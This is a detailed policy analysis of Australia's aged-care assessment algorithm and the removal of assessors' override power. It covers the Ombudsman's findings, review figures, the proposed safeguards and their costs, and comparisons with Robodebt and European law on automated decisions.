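People who sue over cuts to their care are rarely typical of everyone in the programme. The seven Arkansas plaintiffs lost an average of 43% of their hours. According to state data that the plaintiffs cited, by May 2016 the new method had cut hours for 47% of people in the programme and increased them for 43%. Those figures cover only the method's first four months and do not show which changes were right.

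Idaho's 62% is the share of reconsidered budgets that staff raised, and the ruling does not give the number reconsidered. If 300 of the 3,600 participants had sought reconsideration, staff would have raised 186 budgets, or about 5% of the total. If 1,000 had, staff would have raised 620, or about 17%. The ruling also cites no check on whether the higher budgets were correct.

Idaho's programme manager testified that the department had meant to test its tool regularly, but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. Several of the other court orders rest on findings, made before a full trial, about which side would probably win.

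Lawsuits are expensive too. Winmill awarded the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees for about four years of work, excluding work on the motions he decided that day. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that when individuals win ordinary appeals, the algorithm stays the same for the next person. Lawyers are most likely to challenge the system itself when many people lose help at once, as in Arkansas. If a tool gives too little help to twenty people with a rare condition who live in different towns, a court may never review it.

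## The removal of the assessor's override in Australian aged care

Most of what the public knows about Australia's aged care algorithm comes from a Senate inquiry, documents the government released under freedom of information law, and an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. These sources form an unusually full official record of a department removing its assessors' power to override an algorithm.

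Suppose Ruth's mother, Joan, is 81, has Parkinson's disease and lives alone. People must apply to the NDIS before they turn 65, so Joan relies on the aged care system, which already works much as the NDIA plans to work for Ruth. A new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme both began on 1 November 2025. Since then, an assessor who thinks Joan's funding level is too low has been unable to change it.

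### A funding level and a place in the queue

An assessor interviews Joan and enters her answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm uses them to determine whether she qualifies for ongoing help at home and, if so, at what funding level. Another gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.

The eight Support at Home funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' April 2026 analysis, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Adjacent levels differ by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

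The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes three layers in the classification algorithm.

| Layer | What it covers | Where the detail was in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ability | What Joan can do for herself | The Aged Care Rules |
| Met needs | How well her present help covers what she cannot do | The Aged Care Rules |
| Compounding factors | What makes her situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities and similar help | Regression equations outside the Rules |

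Suppose Joan and her neighbour Frank both need help to shower. Frank's wife helps him every morning and nobody helps Joan, so the layer for met needs should distinguish them. If Joan's memory is also failing, the layer for compounding factors might distinguish her from another woman who lives alone and needs the same help.

In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" because independent experts could examine it, and compared its transparency to that of the algorithm used to fund nursing homes. A statistician could read a regression equation, but Joan's family could not have worked out her level from the Rules, because the Rules did not include the equations for compounding factors. The Ombudsman later objected to this lack of public information, calling the IAT a "technological black box".

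The April analysis also argues that errors compound when the algorithm combines the IAT's 11 validated tests, each of which has its own error rate. That can happen, but independent errors can also partly cancel out, so the number of tests doesn't show how accurate the final level is. The analysis also raises a more serious possibility, that the algorithm systematically gives people less support than experts would, particularly those with cognitive, safety or complex needs. Such errors would not cancel out, however many people the department assessed. The analysis does not measure the size of any such gap.

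For some people, the priority category matters more than the level. *Aide à domicile* (2026), from the French news site SocialMag, describes a family's complaint to the Ombudsman about their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease. She had substantial needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her assessment might have been badly out of date by the time her funding arrived.

An override that raises Joan's funding level costs money, but one that raises her priority category also moves her ahead of somebody else for as long as the number of places is fixed. Her assessor can judge how urgent Joan's needs are, but not whether they are more urgent than those of a stranger in another city.

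### The department's reading of the law

Joan's assessor makes a recommendation, and an assessment delegate makes the decision. In a note of 14 October 2025, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing set out the delegate's powers under the Aged Care Act 2024. Section 65 lets the delegate approve Joan's access to funded services. Section 78 lets the delegate decide her classification level, but only by following criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level.

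The department read those criteria as prescriptive. In its view, section 81-10 does not allow an assessor to recommend, or a delegate to approve, an ongoing level of home support that differs from the IAT's result. If that is right, Joan's delegate is in the position that was planned for Ruth's delegate, and the rule against fettering would not help Joan.

The Rules complicate this argument because, by the official's own account, they did not specify the equations for compounding factors. Section 78 binds the delegate to what the rules prescribe, so Joan's lawyer could ask what obliges the delegate to accept the part of the result that comes from those equations. The department might answer that a rule can bind a delegate to a calculation without setting it out.

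EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's conclusion that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, which was also the department's position. He was much more critical of how the department had come to create such a law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components" of its own legal framework.

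Section 78 of the Act leaves the criteria to the rules, so the government might be able to restore some judgement by rewriting section 81-10 of the rules, without changing the Act. That would depend on how much discretion a rule made for section 78 may contain.

### What assessors could still override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* cites evidence at a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and that the removal covered priority as well as classification. The government delivered that budget in May 2024, about eighteen months before the change took effect.

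Assessors seem not to have known that they would lose the override. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, they had expected to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, and lost that ability without public consultation or announcement. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the system a betrayal of what the group had intended. Her reaction shows that at least one person who knew the questions well did not think the answers alone should decide the result, though it does not prove that the algorithm is inaccurate.

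Officials were still working out the instructions less than two weeks before the start. In the email of 19 October, one official thought a draft still had "the authority issue", apparently meaning that it would have told staff to do something the law didn't allow. The department blacked out most of this discussion before releasing it.

On 31 October, the day before the new system began, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual, which limited the override as follows.

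| What the assessor wants to recommend | Override allowed? |
|---|---|
| Short-term restorative care | Yes |
| The end-of-life pathway | Yes |
| Transition care | Yes |
| Residential care, permanent or short-term | Yes, if she is not also recommending ongoing home support |
| Another level of ongoing home support, such as level 4 in place of level 3 | No |

These limits oddly allowed Joan's assessor to override the algorithm to recommend a nursing home, but not to raise her by one level so that she could stay in her own home. The department could reasonably reply that recommending residential care changes the type of care without setting the funding, which other assessors determine. Even so, one aim of Support at Home was to help more people avoid moving into residential care.

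In a response prepared for questions about First Nations people, the department also wrote that assessors would not be able to override the result for them either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests within the IAT. These tests may produce better answers, but they give the assessor no way to correct the level if it still seems wrong when the answers are accurate.

The software kept its override function, but asked for a reason when an assessor used it to change a home support level. It was therefore mainly instructions and monitoring that stopped assessors from using it. From 1 November the department planned to check overrides regularly and to raise any that broke the guidance with assessment organisations, as part of contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. The organisations still had good reason to comply, since the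 department had awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

An assessor's reason for a forbidden override could have been useful evidence. If many assessors had tried to raise the level for people with Parkinson's disease, for instance, the department would have known where to look for a fault. In its talking points, the department treats such overrides mainly as a sign that an organisation needs more support to follow the guidance.

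Researchers also can't measure the effect of removing the override by comparing results before and after November 2025. The eight funding levels, the programme and the Act all began on the same day, so any change in people's funding or complaints could have several causes.

### The case for consistency

The department mainly argues that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding. It also points out that aged care money is limited. Assessors work for many organisations across the country, so there is a real risk that they would use overrides inconsistently.

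The department denies that it has removed clinical judgement. According to its talking points, assessors play a "critical role" by deciding how to conduct the interview, which tests to use and what to record. They then work with the older person on a support plan. According to SocialMag, assessors still help prepare the plan and approve some services, within limits set by the assessment result.

Joan's Parkinson's medication wears off between doses, so a good assessor will ask about her worst hours as well as her best. But once the assessor has recorded both accurately, she cannot use her own judgement to change Joan's level.

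On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae said the algorithm did not replace assessors, but workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked department officials what the point of assessors was if they could not override the result. In The Medical Republic's summary, they answered that people are there to run the tool.

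The department has also attributed wrong results to what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Entry errors may explain some of these results. A delegate who finds an error has 42 days from the decision to request a correction, and better training could prevent other errors. But to show that wrong entries are the main problem, the department would have to correct the answers in a sample of disputed cases and count how many of the results then looked right to clinicians who had examined the person.

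This explanation also depends on the quality of the assessors, because the department relies on their clinical judgement in the scoring to justify allowing none afterwards. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required. It also had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts.

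Telling assessors that the result depends entirely on their entries may also tempt some to change the answers, as caseworkers did with foster payments in the American Midwest. The department's checks on the override function would not catch this.

### What the review figures can show

Joan, or a supporter registered to act for her, can ask the department to reconsider her classification within 28 days of receiving the decision. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that about 800 people had asked for a review of a Support at Home assessment by late March 2026. By June there had been 989 requests, compared with 170 in 2024–25, according to Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service. The department had finalised 606 of the 989.

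| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Missing from the published categories | 65 | 11% |

The published categories add up to only 541, so the outcome of 65 finalised requests is unknown. Another 383 requests were still pending.

The loss of the override may be one reason for the rise from 170 to 989, because an assessor who could correct a result on the spot would have spared some people a formal review. But the programme, the funding levels and the publicity were also new, and any of these could have led more people to complain.

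The review figures do not show how often the algorithm is wrong. Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59% of these. But assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they completed a similar number in the period these figures cover, reviewers changed only about one result in 1,500.

Neither figure is an error rate, partly because people who complain are not typical, as with the American lawsuits. In aged care, the criteria in section 81-10 also limit what a reviewer can do. If Joan's answers are accurate and the software has applied the criteria correctly, a reviewer who follows the department's reading has to affirm her level, even if he agrees with her assessor. Her case would then appear in the figures as a success for the algorithm. Most of the 132 changes probably corrected wrong answers or other mistakes in applying the rules, which are not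 the errors that worry people who want an override.

The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got a new assessment that solved the problem, while others may have given up or died. The Hindustan Times analysis describes the process as cumbersome and stressful, and says people often don't know the reasoning behind their score. Without that reasoning, it is hard for a family to judge whether a review is worth pursuing.

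If the counts from March and June cover the same kind of request, people made about 160 requests a month in the first five months and about 60 a month in the next three. The system may have improved, or families may have learned from each other that a review seldom helps. The department could find out by asking people who disagreed with their level why they had not requested a review.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

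The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced in April 2026 that he would investigate. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the decision and called human oversight essential. MND Australia, the charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints might miss the central issue, which was the algorithm itself.

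Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and consistency. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations that followed the inquiry into the unlawful robodebt scheme and concerned the openness and auditing of automated decisions. According to SocialMag, Anderson also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

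#### Had anyone tested the algorithm?

The department says it held 22,000 live trials in 2023. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate estimates hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. It also reports that the department did not consult providers and consumer advocates before removing the override. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so the 2023 trial could not have tested the version that assessors had to accept in November 2025.

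The department also told him that it had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the classification algorithm. These are better evidence than the 2023 trial because they are more recent and far more numerous, though on their own they do not show how people fared afterwards either. If the government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, it did so before assessors had completed any of these assessments. When Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 data, it had understood that testing would inform how far a human kept final responsibility for funding, but this sequence suggests that the government made at least the main decision first.

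#### What he did not test

The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, EconoTimes reports. Orange City Life paraphrases him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, which is easy to misread as a finding about the error rate. He had complaints and individual cases to support that concern, but no sample from which to estimate a rate. MND Australia's warning in April proved partly right, because the investigation covered the law, the administration and the secrecy in detail but not the algorithm's accuracy.

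His findings are still strong evidence against the way the department introduced the system. Before an agency removes the last human check on a result, it should know that the result is accurate, or at least be able to show outsiders how to check.

#### The recommendations and the replies

One of Anderson's ten recommendations was legislation allowing assessment delegates to substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson also recommended an independent clinical evaluation of the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and a comprehensive review of the legislation and rules on needs assessment.

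News reports differ on who would hold the new power. EconoTimes refers to delegates, while UA.News and Orange City Life refer to assessors. An assessor has visited the person at home and watched her try to stand, while a delegate may know her only from the file. But a delegate who sees hundreds of files can more easily notice when one assessor asks for exceptions far more often than her colleagues.

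The department "noted" the recommendation about substitution, which does not commit it to any action, and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. The ministers, Mark Butler and Sam Rae, were more conciliatory, saying that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and that the government would consider the report carefully.

### Escalation and the exceptional-circumstances route

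The government responded to criticism in stages, without giving assessors back the power to change a level.

| Date | What the government did or planned |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Announced that assessors could refer results they thought wrong to the department |
| 6 October 2026 | Published information about the classification algorithm |
| 16 October 2026 | Announced a stronger review route for some decisions |
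| January 2027 | Expected start of a review route for exceptional circumstances |
| First half of 2027 | Due date for an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms |

Under the July process, an assessor who disagrees with Joan's level can refer the case, and Joan does not have to make the complaint herself. In June, HelloCare had objected to a "modest administrative fix" that the government was presenting as a safeguard. The Ombudsman also doubted that the referral process was sufficient.

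Their doubts have a legal basis. On the department's reading of section 81-10, an official in Canberra has no more power over Joan's level than the delegate had. The official could have a wrong answer corrected or arrange another assessment, but could not give her a higher level based on the same answers.

A second assessment could also be slow. According to the Australian National Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, excluding hospital assessments. Someone with motor neurone disease could lose the use of her hands in that time. A referral would help her only if the department handled it much faster than an ordinary assessment.

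The publication of 6 October answered part of the complaint about secrecy. The Ombudsman welcomed it, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. The department could easily test this by giving a university the recorded answers of 1,000 people, with their names removed, and seeing whether its researchers arrived at the same levels. If they did, other experts could begin to examine whether the weights made sense, though they would still need separate evidence of what help those people required.

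The exceptional-circumstances route could offer more than a referral, depending on its legal test and on whether the person in charge can approve a different level. The Ombudsman welcomed the October announcement but still wanted structural changes. If the route opens in January as planned, it will do so fourteen months after the override ended. The independent review will take longer, and some of the people whose cases prompted it may die before its report is finished.

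### The Senate committee's interim report

A Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report in late November 2026, a year after the programme began. It made 19 recommendations and called for immediate changes to the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators from several parties supported this. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, is a Green, and Anne Ruston, the conservative opposition's aged care spokesperson, said the report confirmed the opposition's view that an algorithm should never have the final say.

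Senators were also concerned about a mechanism for people with complex needs that the government had introduced only weeks earlier. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* says critics found it too inflexible at the point of assessment. A referral to the department takes the decision away from the assessor who has just seen the older person at home, and senators wanted the judgement made during the assessment.

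Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that the committee found flawed scoring causes severe delays in care. The scoring can delay care for an individual who gets the wrong priority category or has to dispute her level. It is less likely to explain the length of the whole queue. On 30 June more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and raising Joan from level 4 to level 5 would not have reduced that number. Figures from earlier in the year showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting. Many were old and very ill, so the figure does not show how many would have lived longer with support.

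The queue also affects how much weight the department's argument about limited money deserves. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June. If assessors had raised 5% of them by one level, about 19,500 people would have received more, at a cost of between A$103 million and A$390 million a year. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from a minor party, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. On that figure, the government could have paid for at least a year of overrides on this scale several times over.

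Rae said the underspending occurred because providers had expanded more slowly than the government expected. If he is right, a higher level might give Joan money that she can't spend, because no local provider has staff to send. Sharkie cited figures from Ageing Australia, which represents providers, suggesting that the sector could have served 30,000 more people. Providers have an interest in saying so, since they would receive the money. Spare capacity probably varies by region, so an override would help Joan much more in a city with available care workers than in a remote town without them.

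The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The bill must pass both houses to become law.

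## The proposed safeguards compared

Labor holds a majority in the House of Representatives, so the override bill cannot become law without the government's votes. The government prefers a narrower safeguard, and the Ombudsman recommended a third option. The three proposals differ mainly in when a person may act and what that person may change.

Suppose Joan's assessor records every answer accurately and the IAT puts her on level 4. Several times a day her medication wears off without warning, and she cannot move for up to 40 minutes. The answers show how much help she needs with each task, but she also needs somebody within reach while she cannot move. Her assessor thinks she should be on level 6, which would give her about A$18,000 more a year.

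### Acting before there is a result

An agency can keep manual processing for groups whom its tool fits badly. In June 2026, the Australian government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the IAT had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. This is only a partial example of manual processing, because the pathway concerns urgency.

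Anne Ruston saw the pathway as proof that the tool had failed. "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't," she said in Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. But a tool can work for most people and fail for one group, and a separate pathway for that group is then a sensible response. A pathway for motor neurone disease may still not help people with other neurological diseases that can progress quickly, such as the rarer multiple system atrophy. People with motor neurone disease also have a national charity to lobby for them, which people with many rarer conditions lack.

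An agency could instead let anyone ask for a manual decision. This would help people whose problems nobody had predicted, but confident families would probably ask most often. An official would have to read reports and set the level of support without the tool. That is slow and expensive and, based on evidence from other fields, often less accurate than using a formula.

Australia mostly confines judgement to the scoring. This adds no delay and costs little, because the assessor is already in Joan's living room. It works well when someone is too proud to say she needs help and a good assessor asks how she manages. It doesn't help Joan, whose answers are already right, and it tempts her assessor to change them. One assessor told HelloCare (2026) that training in May had promised staff the option to override a result. Assessors who prepared for that role and then lost it have a motive to use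 their judgement in another way.

The department has since made it easier to correct the answers. According to *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026), a delegate who spots an error can now return a completed assessment to the assessor, which is faster than a new assessment, but can do this only once. If the delegate notices another mistake after the first is corrected, Joan may still need a new assessment.

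### The assessor's override in the 2026 bill

The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would let the assessor act after seeing the result. David Batt, an MP who supports the bill, says in his statement *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that it aims to ensure a computerised tool "supports – rather than replaces" professional judgement.

Accounts differ on when the bill would let an assessor override the tool. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes a power to change a result that the assessor judges inaccurate. Aged Care Insite describes a power to act when the tool has under-identified a person's needs or priority. Joan would qualify under either version, but only HelloCare's would let an assessor lower a level. A power that only raises levels protects people from assessors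 under pressure to save money, but every mistaken override adds to spending.

Egan reports that the amendments, at subsections 62(1A) and 76(1A) of the Aged Care Act, would keep the assessor's authority to "record an assessment outcome based on their professional judgment". Joan's funding also depends on the delegate, who decides her classification under section 78 and must follow the criteria in the rules. If those criteria still required the algorithm's level, the assessor could record level 6 but the delegate might have no power to approve it. For an override to work, the assessment provisions, section 78 and the rules must therefore be consistent with each other.

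The bill would also require Joan's notice to explain how the assessor used the tool and how professional judgement contributed to the outcome. If this applied to every decision, an assessor who kept level 4 would have to explain that too, and so would be less tempted to agree with the tool just to save work. A department could defeat the purpose by putting the same paragraph in every letter.

Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a reassessment. This would help people who were assessed while no override existed, but it would lengthen the queue. If 200,000 people were assessed in the first year and 5% of them asked for a reassessment, assessors would have to conduct 10,000 extra interviews.

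The bill had its second reading in the Senate on 2 July 2026 (OpenAustralia, 2026) and passed that morning, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with David Pocock and the Coalition, the main opposition group, and Labor voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that Sam Rae promised the government would instead develop its own mechanism over the winter.

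Ageing Australia supported a change in the law and said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Those examples can show what kinds of case go wrong, but not how often this happens or how many correct results assessors would change if allowed to.

### Substitution by a delegate

The Ombudsman wanted Parliament to let a delegate substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests, EconoTimes reports. Orange City Life describes this more loosely as a power to override the algorithm "if it made a mistake". That wording could exclude Joan, because the algorithm applied its criteria correctly. "Clinically inappropriate" fits her case much better, since a clinician can explain why level 4 leaves her unsafe.

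The "best interests" ground is much wider. Courts use that phrase in decisions about one child or one adult who cannot decide for herself. A higher level would be in nearly every older person's interests, but the programme has limited money. Without guidance on how far to weigh Joan's interests against those of people still waiting, a delegate would have no reason under this test to refuse anyone.

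Substitution would take longer than an assessor's override, perhaps a few days, because a delegate would have to read the file and might need to phone the assessor. But someone other than the assessor who formed a bond with Joan would check the request. A delegate who has never met Joan might refuse out of caution, and a busy one might approve every request from an assessor she trusts. Publishing how often delegates agree with assessors would help reveal either problem.

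### Escalation and exceptional circumstances

The referral process that began in July 2026 can correct Joan's answers but not her level, so it doesn't help her when her answers are already right. It also adds another person who might be tempted to distort them.

A central team has one advantage over an individual assessor in that it can compare referrals from across the country. If the department then added a question or changed a weight, that would help people whose assessors never made a referral.

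The exceptional-circumstances route, which should open in January 2027, could go further if the law lets an official approve a different level. Before the Senate vote, the government said its planned intervention was for "outlier" cases. If software is used to find outliers among the recorded answers, it will miss Joan, because her answers resemble those of thousands of other people and the questionnaire doesn't record the important fact about her. So an assessor would need to be able to start the process.

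The word "exceptional" could also exclude her. Medication often wears off in people with Parkinson's disease, so an official might decide that her circumstances are ordinary for someone with her illness. A test based on harm, such as a serious risk of injury without more support, would cover people with a common problem that the tool handles badly. But it could be used far more widely than intended, as the British substantial-risk rule was for a time.

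Aged Care Insite reports that sector leaders want professional judgement in every assessment, not only in outlier cases. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, said that allowing older people and independent advocates to escalate a decision was "a step in the right direction". He also wanted clearer appeal rights and a way to reflect changes in a person's circumstances. An independent advocate would be especially useful to someone whose assessor saw no problem with the result.

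### Review after the decision

Internal review and the Administrative Review Tribunal are good at catching cases where staff misread a rule or ignored evidence. But they are slow, and they must apply the same criteria as Joan's delegate.

An agency can also misuse review figures. HelloCare notes that the government cites the low rate of formal reviews as evidence that the system works, while others in the sector think older people find the process difficult and unfamiliar. If few people can use the review process, the low rate may still help persuade ministers that no other safeguard is necessary.

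### What the designs would cost

The staff time a safeguard requires depends on how many people use it. In this example, assessors complete 200,000 assessments a year, 5% of them go through one of the processes below, and a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year. The time per case is invented.

| Safeguard | Extra time per case | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with written reasons | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 3 |
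| Substitution by a delegate | 1 hour | 10,000 | 6 |
| Escalation to a central team | 2 hours | 20,000 | 12 |
| Internal review | 4 hours | 40,000 | 24 |
| Manual processing | 6 hours | 60,000 | 36 |

Even 36 employees might cost only about A$5 million a year. Raising all 10,000 people by one level would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year, because adjacent levels differ by A$5,300 to A$20,000. People who object to the cost of human judgement are therefore mostly objecting to the cost of the care that employees might approve. A treasury can fairly worry about that cost, but a cheap safeguard that never raises anyone's level saves money by leaving people like Joan without help.

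### Robodebt and the promised framework

Critics often compare the aged care and NDIS systems with Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme checked the income people had reported to the welfare agency against their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match and the person could not provide other evidence, the software often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

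Suppose Liam earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income was A$26,000, so the averaging made it look as if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when he had no work. He had to find old payslips to show he did not owe money. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averaging was unlawful. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

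HelloCare reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the IAT with Robodebt because assessors cannot override the algorithm. The comparison only partly fits. Robodebt had no proper legal basis, whereas Parliament provided for binding methods in both aged care and the NDIS. Letting staff waive individual Robodebt debts would also have left the unlawful calculation in place for everyone else. Joan's position is more like Liam's in another way, since both have to show that a computer's result is wrong without a clear account of how it was reached.

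The commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation called for a person with the power to override a result, so a department could publish its algorithm, pass every audit and offer prompt reviews, and still leave Joan on level 4.

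Progress on the framework has been slow. In its November 2023 response, the government agreed to consider one, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Meanwhile, Parliament has continued to write rules for individual schemes, such as the 2026 provisions on computer programs in the NDIS Act. The Ombudsman held the health department responsible for failing to comply with both recommendations, although no single department could have created the national framework or audit body alone.

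A later failure in the welfare system shows that changing the law isn't enough. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that Parliament gave officials more discretion in 2022 over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment, but nobody updated the largely automated system to match. The fault lasted more than two years. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* reports that the system cancelled payments automatically without taking account of the job seeker's circumstances. If the override bill became law, someone would have to check that the software waited for the assessor's decision and then used it.

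### Duties of human involvement in Europe and Britain

Unlike Australian law, European law includes a general protection against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A cut in care funding would easily meet that threshold.

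Article 22 still applies if an employee only clicks "approve". Guidance from European data protection regulators requires oversight by somebody with "the authority and competence to change the decision". Ruth's NDIS delegate, who could approve the budget but not replace it, would probably not meet that requirement. SocialMag reports that France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, similarly says human control of public algorithms must be concrete and meaningful.

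The European Court of Justice extended the protection in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it information about her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the result, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had not made the decision.

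The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could also apply to a support-needs tool whose result an official almost always adopts. An agency might reply that the process was not wholly automated, because an assessor had interviewed the person and chosen the ratings. The ruling weakens that argument because it focuses on how much the final decision depends on the calculated result, but it does not settle how much human judgement in the ratings is enough.

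Article 22 also has exceptions, including a wide one for public agencies. A country can authorise fully automated decisions by law, but that law must itself contain suitable safeguards. When an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent instead, the article guarantees at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data, and these matter for almost any disability assessment. A European parliament might therefore be able to set Ruth's budget by formula, but it would have to justify using her health data and provide suitable protection for her rights.

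The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate aspects of a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

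A delegate who approved hundreds of plans without reading them would fail this test. It is harder to classify one who studied every page but had to accept the calculated amount. If the decision counted as solely automated, the agency would have to tell Ruth about it, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked. The person who intervened would still have to follow the benefit rules. If those rules allowed only ten hours, that person could explain the decision carefully but couldn't give Ruth more help.

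The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an override. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output". Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them. An amendment postponed these duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

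The Act may not cover many support-needs tools, because it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and it is uncertain whether a simple regression would count as AI. The Act might therefore require that staff can override a complex learning system that set Joan's level wrongly, but not a fixed table that made the same error and did her the same harm.

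### When oversight protects a poor tool

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green's review of 41 policies, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green says people often can't do the job the policies assign them, because they defer to bad results or override good ones. His experiment with Yiling Chen found that people could not tell how accurate a risk score was. Yet he argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public, so an agency can introduce a poor tool and then blame the overseer when it causes harm.

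In Joan's case, the department could restore the override and stop working on a better question about medication. Her assessor would have to notice the problem each time, and someone with a less observant assessor would stay on level 4. If that person fell, the department could ask why the assessor had not used the override.

Green would put more responsibility on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that people could oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and evidence before the agency introduced the tool. This would have been a demanding test for the IAT, because the Ombudsman found that the earlier trials and consultations had not covered the version now in use.

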